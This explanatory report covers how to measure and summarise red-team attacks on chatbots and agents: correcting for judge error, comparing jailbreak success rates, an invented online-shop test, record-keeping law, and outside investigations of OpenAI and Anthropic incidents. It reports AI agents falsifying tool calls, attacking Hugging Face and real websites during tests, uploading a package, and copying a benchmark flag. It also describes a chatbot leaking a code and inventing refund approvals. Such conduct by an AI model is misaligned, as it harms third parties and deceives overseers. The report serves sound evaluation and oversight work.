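Suppose an attack succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge correctly flags 90% of successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of failures (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, or 180 attempts in total. The reported success rate is 18% when the true rate is 10%, and half of the flagged attempts are false alarms.

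The tester can reverse this if she knows how often the judge errs. Let t be the true rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and r the reported rate. Then

r = s·t + f·(1 − t)

r = f + (s − f)·t

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, t = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval when a language model has scored the results.

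*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long attacks on chatbots, compares its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge caught 104 of 122 violations (85%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses (9.6%). With those error rates, a reported violation rate of 18% would correspond to a true rate of about 11%. But because the check included only 157 harmless responses, the false-positive rate could be between 6% and 15%, which would put the corrected rate between about 15% and 4%. A summary that gives only the 11% figure would leave out this uncertainty.

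The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. If s is only slightly larger than f, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in r become large errors in t. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a tester who reuses error rates measured on one model for another assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted scope, therefore reports the uncorrected rate as its main result, alongside a lower bound from violations that software could verify. It gives the corrected rate only to show how much judge error might matter. This arrangement also suits a summary, because the reader can see how much the correction changed the rate.

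If a judge misses nearly every fault, no formula can recover much about the true rate from its results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault in an AI agent for customer transactions. If such a judge reports a rate of 0%, the true rate could be almost anything, and only people reading the records can narrow it down.

False positives inflate the success rate most when one flagged reply is enough to count a goal as achieved. With a false-positive rate of 10% and 20 attempts per goal, a judge would count 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of goals as achieved against a chatbot that never failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice with best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers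 corrected for false positives.

In some tests, the judge's verdict after each turn also guides the attacker's next move. A wrong verdict can then make the attacker drop an approach that was working, and the tester can't undo this by correcting the final rate.

### When two rates can be compared

Risk owners often want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, or which of two products to buy. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using attack success rates to answer such questions. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

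Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from an earlier study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation samples many replies from the target under different sampling settings. GCG uses a gradient-based search to find a string to add to the prompt. The study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies to each prompt, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG produced one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies give it a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap might come entirely from the number of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it generated during its search.

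They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat the same harmful requests 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on this model. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attack's apparent strength may have come from repetition.

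Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fictional-story attack by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies per goal and the story attack could generate only one. When each could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The rewriting attack was also allowed fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

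Rates can also fail the measurement condition even when the same judge scores both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On system A, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. A buyer comparing these rates would choose system A, although the two systems are equally vulnerable.

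Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change an attack's reported success rate. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing, the attack succeeded in 4 (2.7%). The translation attack ranked first of eight under the keyword judge and last under the language model. For one target, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. The researchers did not measure the stricter judge's accuracy, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but it is probably much closer than 96.0%.

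The attack goals may not represent the harm the risk owner cares about. When Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. If a model had answered all ten, the attack success rate in that category would have been 100%, even though only one prompt clearly violated the policy.

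Even when both conditions hold, a small gap between success rates may be due to chance. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks on models that read images, with 100 attempts per attack and target. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack succeeded 64% of the time and an older one 20%. Their 95% intervals, 54% to 73% and 13% to 29%, are far apart. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best attack succeeded 85% of the time and the older one 84%, a gap too small to show that either is better.

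### The Llama Scout figures

The test of Llama Scout by Dheekonda and colleagues shows how a prominent success rate can obscure several different counts. The rate was 85%, for 674 attacks on 68 goals. All three researchers work at Dreadnode, and operators need its commercial platform to use the agent, so the company benefits if the agent looks effective. That is a good reason to check how the figures fit together, though it doesn't make them wrong.

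| Outcome | Number | Share of 674 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |
| "Findings" | 573 | 85.0% |

The 85% matches the number of findings divided by the number of attacks, though Dheekonda and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. Only 421 attacks ended in full or partial compliance, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. This fits the severity ratings, since 421 findings were rated medium or higher and 152 were rated low. If a risk owner takes "success" to mean that the model did what the attacker wanted, the rate is about 60%.

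The rates for the three attack types must use yet another definition, because Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for two types and 96% for the third, and no weighted average of these can be as low as 85%. They may have counted goals on which an attack succeeded at least once. They also state that 34.4% of findings were critical, but the 232 critical findings are 34.4% of the attacks and 40.5% of the findings.

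The 674 attacks involved 7,727 trials, about 11 per attack and 114 per goal. With that many trials, even occasional false positives could inflate the rate considerably. Dheekonda and colleagues give no error rates for the judge, which was also the attacker. They acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people reclassify a finding and recalculates the totals.

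This version of Llama Scout produced harmful material under these attacks, and the paper describes eight cases in enough detail for a reader to see what went wrong. Some attacks worked without a disguise such as an encoding or a persona, so filtering out disguised requests would not be enough.

The figures don't show that 85% of attempts by ordinary users would succeed, that Llama Scout is more dangerous than another model, or that an agent finds more than skilled people do. They also don't cover later versions. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication or checked whether newer versions fixed the problems. A company that uses Llama Scout could reasonably restrict it and order its own test, but it should not copy the 85% into its risk register.

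### A one-page summary of 600 runs

In an invented example, an online shop plans to release a chatbot that can look up orders and make refunds. Its system prompt contains a staff discount code. Testers ran an attacker model 200 times for each of three goals: to get the code, to see another customer's order, and to get a refund without a manager's approval. The order and payment services were simulated, and the testers reset them to the same starting state before each run so that a refund in one run could not affect the next. *HAVE* (2026) describes the same precaution for testing software exploits, where a failed attempt can leave a program in an unpredictable state.

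The judge flagged 30 runs, few enough for two people to read them all. Reading them is better than correcting the rate with a formula because it shows which flags were false alarms. The testers wrote this summary for the head of online sales.

| Item | Statement | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to release the chatbot on 2 November with refunds switched on | |
| Version and scope | Chatbot 2.3 with system prompt 14, in English, tested on 5 and 6 October | 001–600 |
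| Attacker effort | One attacker model, 200 runs per goal, at most 20 messages per run | 001–600 |
| Discount code | The chatbot revealed it in 12 of 200 runs (6%; 95% interval 3% to 10%) | 014, 022, 037, 051, 068, 083, 097, 112, 139, 156, 171, 188 |
| Another customer's order | The chatbot revealed none in 200 runs (the true rate is probably below 1.5%) | 201–400 |
| Refund without approval | The chatbot made one in 2 of 200 runs (1%; 95% interval 0.3% to 3.6%) | 447, 583 |
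| Consequence | Anyone with the code gets 30% off until the shop changes it; each refund paid out £150 | 014, 447, 583 |
| Affected controls | The reply filter missed the code when spaces separated its letters; the payment service accepted approval numbers that the chatbot had invented | The 12 code runs; 447, 583 |
| False alarms | In nine runs, the chatbot made up an order that belonged to nobody; in seven, it gave a wrong code or only promised a refund | 209, 233, 251, 274, 302, 318, 345, 366, 391; 009, 045, 076, 120, 148, 193, 512 |
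| Possible misses | Reviewers read 100 of the 570 unflagged runs at random and found no success, but about 15 could remain | Sample list 1 |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, longer conversations, attackers who know how the filter works | |

The head of online sales can use this page to reach a different decision about each weakness. The refund problem occurs one-sixth as often as the leaked code, but each case costs £150, and the payment service should obviously check approval numbers. She might release the chatbot with refunds switched off until someone fixes the service. The code leaks in only 6% of conversations, but a customer who starts 20 conversations has about a 71% chance of getting it, and one customer can post it for everyone else. Removing the code from the system prompt may be cheaper than improving the filter.

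She can also see that a retest of the refund goal needs about 300 runs, because an attack that still worked 1% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing in all 200 runs of a shorter test.

Each statement about a result refers to a run that the risk owner or her staff can open. If the developer disputes that the chatbot revealed the code, she and the developer can look at run 014 together. An auditor who suspects that the reviewers dismissed flagged runs too quickly can check the list of false alarms.

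### A misleading summary of the same runs

The same testers could also have sent her this:

> In 600 security tests aligned with OWASP and NIST guidance, our chatbot resisted 97.7% of attacks. No customer data was exposed.

The percentage is correct, since 586 of the 600 runs had no confirmed success. But it averages three goals with very different consequences, and the 200 runs in which the chatbot protected customers' orders make the other results look better. Adding more runs on that goal would raise the percentage without making the chatbot safer. The reader also can't tell that the 600 tests covered three goals, one attacker and one language, or that the chatbot paid out two refunds.

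The claim about customer data is true of the runs, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the chatbot protects customer data in general, which 200 attempts by one attacker can't establish.

A tester who wanted a larger security budget could mislead in the other direction. If she left out the human review, she could write that attackers achieved 100% of their goals, because the judge flagged at least one run for each goal. A reader who saw only one of these headlines could not tell that the same records could produce the other. To prevent this, the tester needs to report each goal separately and put the counts beside the percentages.

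### Severity scores and category labels

Severity scores are supposed to direct attention to the worst findings. On Dreadnode's platform, severity depends on the category of the goal and a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the target complied. For example, a leaked system prompt or a misused tool is rated "critical" at 0.9 or above, while biased content can be rated no higher than "high".

By these rules, the chatbot that spelled out HERON in a poem would probably have a critical vulnerability, although the word protects only a game. All 14 confirmed successes in the shop's test would probably be critical too, so the labels would not help the head of online sales choose between the discount code and the refunds. The two differ in how much they cost the shop, who can exploit them and how easily the shop can undo the damage. The score reflects none of this, because the judge's only input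 is the conversation.

The thresholds also create differences that may not be real. A response scored 0.89 falls one level below a response scored 0.90, yet a model could easily give both scores to the same response if it scored it twice. The labels are still useful for deciding which of several hundred transcripts to read first. A person who knows the business should then set the severity that appears in the summary and, if that severity differs from the automatic one, record the reason.

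Mappings to public frameworks have a narrower use. They let a company send findings to the right team and see which kinds of risk nobody has tested. OWASP's list of ten major risks for applications built on language models, for example, labels prompt injection as LLM01. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what organisations should do to manage AI risks.

Dreadnode's platform assigns these labels from the goal's category and the type of attack. It doesn't use the target's reply, so a refusal that counts as a finding would get the same label as a full jailbreak. In the Llama Scout case, the NIST label was MEASURE 2.7, which Dheekonda and colleagues describe as "measuring AI risk". That is an activity rather than a weakness, and any red-team test might receive the label. Help Net Security cautions that a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance labels is "easy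 to mistake for security". A risk owner can take a label to mean that someone looked at this kind of risk, but she needs the results to know what they found.

### Reports written by a model

Testers increasingly use language models to write reports on attack runs, because a model can report on every run in seconds. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that pits an attacking agent against a defending one on a small practice network of Windows machines. After each round, a judge model decides which side won. When the run ends, the judge's software gives a model the complete history, and the model writes a report of what each side did and why.

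Zheng and Zhu had two human security experts independently assess a sample of 50 reports. The experts checked whether each change of strategy had a clear trigger and outcome, whether the defender's detections appeared alongside the attacker's reasoning, and whether the report distinguished two kinds of backtracking. Zheng and Zhu give an intraclass correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 88% agreement on the individual assessments. They conclude that the reports reach "a usable reference standard".

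Both numbers measure how far the two experts agreed with each other, not how far the reports agreed with the logs. Agreement could be just as high if both experts thought a report was poor, and Zheng and Zhu don't give the actual ratings. The check shows that people can assess such reports consistently, which is a useful first step. To find out whether the reports are accurate, someone would have to compare each statement with the log, count the wrong ones, and search the log for important events that the report left out. A similar figure in the same paper, 0.84, concerns expert ratings of the attacks rather than the reports.

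The sample report in the ZERO-APT paper lists two of the attacker's techniques as "blocked by Defender", but the defender only reads logs and raises alarms. It cannot stop a command. "Blocked" means that the judge accepted an alarm and ruled that the attacker's results for that round don't count. A risk owner who didn't know these rules would think that her defences had stopped the attack, when they had only detected it.

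The report also states that the attacker's planner "determines" that a group of alternative techniques has a more than 80% chance of detection. A language model estimated this figure during the run, but in a report it looks like a measured rate. Models can also make subtler errors, like those of the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation, such as adopting the viewpoint of the agent under review. A machine-written report is therefore best treated as a draft. A tester can have the model attach a run number and a log entry to every statement. The tester can then delete any statement without them and check the rest before the risk owner sees the report.

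### How short the summary can be

The full version of ZERO-APT's sample report takes about 2,500 words to cover a four-round run. At that length, reports on the shop's 600 runs would total 1.5 million words, and the head of online sales would read none of them. A serious finding buried in a long report can be missed as easily as one left out of a short report, yet the tester can later claim to have disclosed it. A single page that includes the serious findings is better for a busy reader.

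With a summary, the risk owner depends more on the tester's judgement about what to leave out. The shop's summary gives the limit of 20 messages per run, but not how many messages the successful attacks took. If most of them needed 18, the shop could prevent those by ending conversations after ten, and she might prefer that to delaying the release. If most needed only three, the same limit would annoy customers without stopping most of the attacks. The tester may have left the number out because they didn't know the shop could limit the length of conversations.

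A detail belongs in the summary if any plausible value of it would change the risk owner's decision. The number of messages matters once someone has suggested limiting it, but the attacker's exact wording usually doesn't. The tester can't judge this alone, because she may not know which options the risk owner has. It helps if they agree on the possible decisions before testing starts, while the tester can still arrange to collect the numbers each decision needs.

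The links also let the risk owner recover some of the lost context herself. In a few minutes, she could read runs 447 and 583 and see how ordinary the conversations looked before the chatbot invented an approval number. She should also read a few runs chosen at random, since the links lead only to problems the tester noticed.

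## Who must keep attack records and who may see them

The online shop's one-page summary is useful only while someone still has the runs it refers to. If the testers delete run 447 in December and the shop disputes a refund with its payment company in January, the head of online sales will have the run number but not the record. The law and the testers' contract with the shop determine whether the testers must keep the run and who may read it. For the largest AI developers, retention and access also depend on terms they negotiate with outside investigators.

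### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A developer with a duty to test must attack its own system. A duty to document means it must write down how it tested and what it found. A duty to retain means it must keep the raw record, including transcripts and logs, and a duty to disclose means it must show something to a regulator, a customer or the public.

A company can meet one of these duties and neglect the rest. The shop's testers could carry out all 600 runs, write an accurate page about them and erase every transcript the same evening. They would have met the duties to test and to document, but nobody could rescore the replies.

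The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover AI systems in use rather than red-team tests. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. If someone attacks the screening software after its release, the log may contain the attacker's messages, but not the attacker's reasoning or a judge's verdict on the attack.

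Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the evaluation results and a detailed description of the measures for internal or external red-teaming. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Neither provision clearly requires them to keep the test transcripts, which are much longer than a description.

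The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering raw records. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as trajectories, from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. They also agree to supply any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

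The second promise matters more than the first when successes are rare. If the shop's testers drew five of their 600 runs at random, there would be an 89% chance of drawing none of the 14 confirmed successes. The reader would see the two refunds only because someone had judged them important.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so how they test depends largely on what they have promised. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

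That last duty applies only when a developer redacts a published document, so it doesn't cover a test transcript that never appeared in any draft of the document. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has its own reason to keep the transcripts that support its claims.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped deploying the model. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, which contains no such duty. Developers therefore can't rely on descriptions of the June bill and would need to check whether the amended Act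 kept the replication requirement.

Even the original wording would not have guaranteed a complete attack record. A developer could have let others replicate a procedure by keeping the configuration, the attack code and the results. An outsider could then have rerun the test, but could have rescored the model's original replies only if the developer had included them in the results.

| Legal text | Test | Document | Keep the raw record | Disclose |
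|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | No | No | Only logs of the system in use | Those logs, to authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Documentation, to the AI Office on request |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Enough to supply samples | Samples, to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | In summary | Only the unredacted text of redacted documents | Summaries, to the public |
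| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | As the developer's own safety protocol provides | In enough detail to replicate the procedure | Information on tests and results | Redacted safety protocol, to the public |

### Guidance without legal force

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document the test sets, metrics and tools they use to evaluate a system. An organisation could follow this recommendation without keeping any transcripts.

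Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so it creates no duties either. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Auditability is one, and traceable identity, which means being able to tell which agent did what, is another. The invented names on the Hugging Face attackers' message board show why an auditor needs both.

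Bengio and colleagues also state that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is a reason to make some of the voluntary practices binding. But they find that practices vary widely in maturity and that managing systems of many agents is still a research problem. A law that fixed a detailed log format now might soon be out of date, but a duty to keep whatever the harness recorded would not depend on the format.

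None of the laws in the table was written for businesses like the online shop. The shop did not develop the model behind its chatbot, and a shopping assistant is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Data protection law may even give the shop a reason to delete records, because a transcript containing a real customer's order is personal data. If the shop wants its testers to keep records of the 600 runs, it has to put that in the contract.

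### The right to learn about a fault later

Suppose the testing company discovers in January that one version of its harness sometimes failed to reset the simulated payment service between runs. An approval number left over from an earlier run might then have allowed a refund to go through. The head of online sales would want to know whether run 447 or run 583 used that version, because two refunds are her only evidence of the weakness. If the company did not record the harness version for each run, it may not be able to tell her.

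An opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that buyers should have a contractual right to this answer. It cites the misconfigured hacking tests of 2026, which include the Anthropic incidents and a test OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI ran its test with Irregular, the outside company that had also built Anthropic's exercises. The fictional target's name matched a real web domain, and the model exploited the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

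Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same issue in one test scenario, which is the strongest evidence for the column's argument. A contract that required notice only when a customer's own test went wrong would not have helped a customer who had run the same scenario without visible harm. Careful scoping would not have helped either, because each customer could have listed its permitted targets correctly and still used a faulty environment.

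The column proposes three contract terms. The first would require a dated record of every run, with the version of the harness or environment, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. The record should also show whether the customer shared infrastructure with others.

Under the second term, the testing company must notify a customer of any material fault in an environment that the customer's runs used, even if the company found the fault during someone else's test. The notice should state which runs were affected, their dates, which control failed, whether there was any contact with outside networks, and what evidence is still missing.

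The third term lets the customer ask the company to check which of its past runs used the faulty configuration. By the time anyone asks, the company may have deleted the logs, or the team that ran the test may not know which version of the harness it used. A company that has promised an answer has a reason to keep the logs and record the harness version from the start.

The burden on the testing company looks small, since a list of versions and settings takes far less space than a transcript and the company doesn't have to reveal anything about its other customers. Deciding which faults are material is harder. The testing company would make that decision, and it may lose business each time it admits a fault. A contract can reduce this conflict of interest by naming some faults that always count, such as an unintended route to the internet or a target name that leads to a real organisation.

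The first term also depends on recording the network access each run actually had. In Anthropic's incidents, the network settings in force were not the intended ones. If the testing company stores only the intended settings, its search will miss every affected run. The harness could instead try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and log whether it succeeded.

### Six days at OpenAI

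OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let outsiders investigate their models' break-ins, on quite different terms. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on July 29, 2026 to answer seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

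The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for preventing another incident. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want this information at least as much as an account of the attack.

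OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received the larger set of transcripts, which covered most of the relevant activity, only on the third visit. If the work had ended on schedule, their public report would have been based on a poor sample, and they might not have known how poor it was.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the main model. They worked directly with the 1.2 million message board entries that began with the agents' usual prefix, and checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't.

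OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and the two sides tried to agree on wording for each redaction. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

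METR's policy is not to accept payment for such assessments, and OpenAI paid only for the computing. But the investigators had no right to return, and an outside group that wants access to the next incident has a reason not to annoy the company that grants it. The report includes damaging findings, such as OpenAI's agents falsifying tool calls and attacking a real company, but readers can't know whether the same investigators would have written a harsher report if they had been guaranteed access.

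Before this investigation was published, METR had described what it thinks a thorough one needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have parts of the training data removed to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the description of a narrower investigation.

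### Eight weeks at Anthropic

On September 9, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four known incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

With access to other periods, METR can investigate whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded. The employees' permission to speak matters because a transcript can't show why someone configured the test as they did. Staff who fear breaking a confidentiality agreement may answer vaguely or not at all.

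Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, before the investigation began. Having to give someone else a complete collection can expose gaps that a company overlooks when only its own staff will use it.

Eight weeks from the announcement was November 4, although the work may have started later. METR's publications on Anthropic from October and early November 2026 cover other subjects. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. On November 5, METR published two pieces on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This work is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

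Anthropic's written terms are better, but the narrower investigation at OpenAI produced a long and often critical public report within a month of the agreement. A fair comparison has to wait until METR reports its findings on the incidents and what Anthropic let it see.

Anthropic has given METR broader access for general risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It hopes evaluators with deep access can publish evidence and conclusions instead. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

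The same story reports that other evaluators will have less freedom. Those doing narrow investigations, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Others will receive more information and won't need approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic chooses the evaluator in each case, and experts quoted by Reuters see this as a threat to independence.

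### A veto, a redaction and a silent redaction

What readers see in an outside report depends on what the company could remove from it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. The three made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not change their conclusions during its review.

A company's veto over reviews can mislead readers even when the company didn't use it on the review they are reading. If a company commissions four reviews and blocks the three critical ones, the fourth can truthfully include a statement that the company removed nothing from it, and readers will have no way to learn about the others. The tester who played the secret-word game four times and filed only one run hid results in the same way. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers can't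 confirm from the published reviews that it hasn't.

Under the terms for METR's new access, Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms probably took hard negotiation.

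Reviewers' right to mention a redaction is valuable, but it does not let readers see the redacted evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

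In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The redactions therefore did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic, though this does not show whether METR was right about the threshold.

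In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the evidence is commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had argued in September for more openness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An auditor's approval means little without an agreed standard, and researchers can't develop one if they have to rely on other people's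 opaque judgement.

The amount of evidence the public needs therefore depends partly on the question. If an auditor confirms that the shop's chatbot made two unapproved refunds, few people will need to read the transcripts, because everyone agrees on what a refund is. But an outside expert's one-line verdict would not have settled whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, because Anthropic reached one conclusion in July and another in September from the same transcript. McCandlish's argument is strongest for trade secrets about training and weaker for records of how a model behaved, which reveal less about how to build one.

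### What publication can damage

Other people may be able to reuse a published attack. If the shop released run 447 before fixing the payment service, customers could copy the conversation and collect £150 each. After the fix, the transcript would be nearly harmless and might help other shops. Delaying publication therefore solves much of the problem for a hosted chatbot, but it works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall copies already in use.

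Transcripts may also contain information about victims. An agent that breaks into a real company copies whatever it reads into its transcript, including passwords and customer data. The company can change its passwords, but its customers, who never agreed to take part in a test, can't replace their names and addresses.

Attack records can contain trade secrets, because the system prompt, the tools and the model's raw reasoning may show rivals how a developer trains or directs its agents. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate this risk, since they can hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. Letting an evaluator see the unredacted text and publicly dispute redactions provides some protection against this.

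Finally, publication can spoil later tests. A model may learn a task's solution from a published transcript during training, or find it online during the test, as an agent did when it copied a Cybench flag from the organisers' repository. Some benchmark makers add a unique string to their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers cooperate.

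Information about how a test is scored can also do harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face attack got their mistaken belief about the scorer from the published ExploitGym paper. Keeping the scoring method secret would make it harder for agents to cheat, but also harder for people to tell whether the scores are sound. A tester could publish a retired set of tasks with its scoring code and keep the current set private.

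### Four ways to open a record

| Arrangement | Who can check the record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Critics don't need permission | Nobody can take it back |
| Redacted release | Anyone, except for the missing parts | Protects victims and secrets | Readers depend on whoever made the cuts |
| Controlled access | Approved researchers | They can study the full record with their own tools | The owner decides who gets in |
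| On-site inspection | A few named investigators | They can question staff and request more data | Nobody else can repeat their work |

Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's PyPI run in September so that others could build on its analysis. Anthropic considered this run the most worrying of the incidents.

With the transcript, outsiders can check whether Anthropic's quotations are accurate and representative of the rest of the run. They can also rescore each passage of reasoning for signs that the model recognised the real internet, and compare their result with Anthropic's 1%. But without access to the same version of Mythos 5, they can't repeat the experiments in which Anthropic edited the transcript and restarted the model, so they still have to trust Anthropic or an evaluator with access for those results.

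The transcript also covers only one of the seven runs in the four incidents. Outsiders can use it to check claims about Mythos 5's behaviour in that run, but not to find out how many other incidents Anthropic's searches missed. They would need access to the wider collection to investigate that, and nobody could responsibly publish 481 million transcripts full of web addresses, credentials and test solutions.

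The case also shows that a redaction may hide little. *Edition 14* of the newsletter readwrite (Hakan, 2026) describes an online group that searches the open web for traces of AI agents. On September 6, three days before Anthropic released the transcript, a member of the group claimed to know more about one of the incidents. He had correctly identified the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and he thought he had written up his findings about a month earlier, soon after Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins.

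Deleting the package's name from the transcript would therefore not have kept it secret. An agent that acts on the internet leaves traces in other people's systems, and anyone who finds them can match them with a published account. A developer deciding what to redact also has to consider what other information readers could combine with the text. The most reliable way to protect a victim is to warn it before publication and give it time to change its passwords.

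The same traces help anyone who wants to check the developer's account. A package registry is outside the developer's control, so a matching entry there is independent evidence that the transcript describes a real event. Redacting every date and name would protect the victims somewhat better but make this check much harder.

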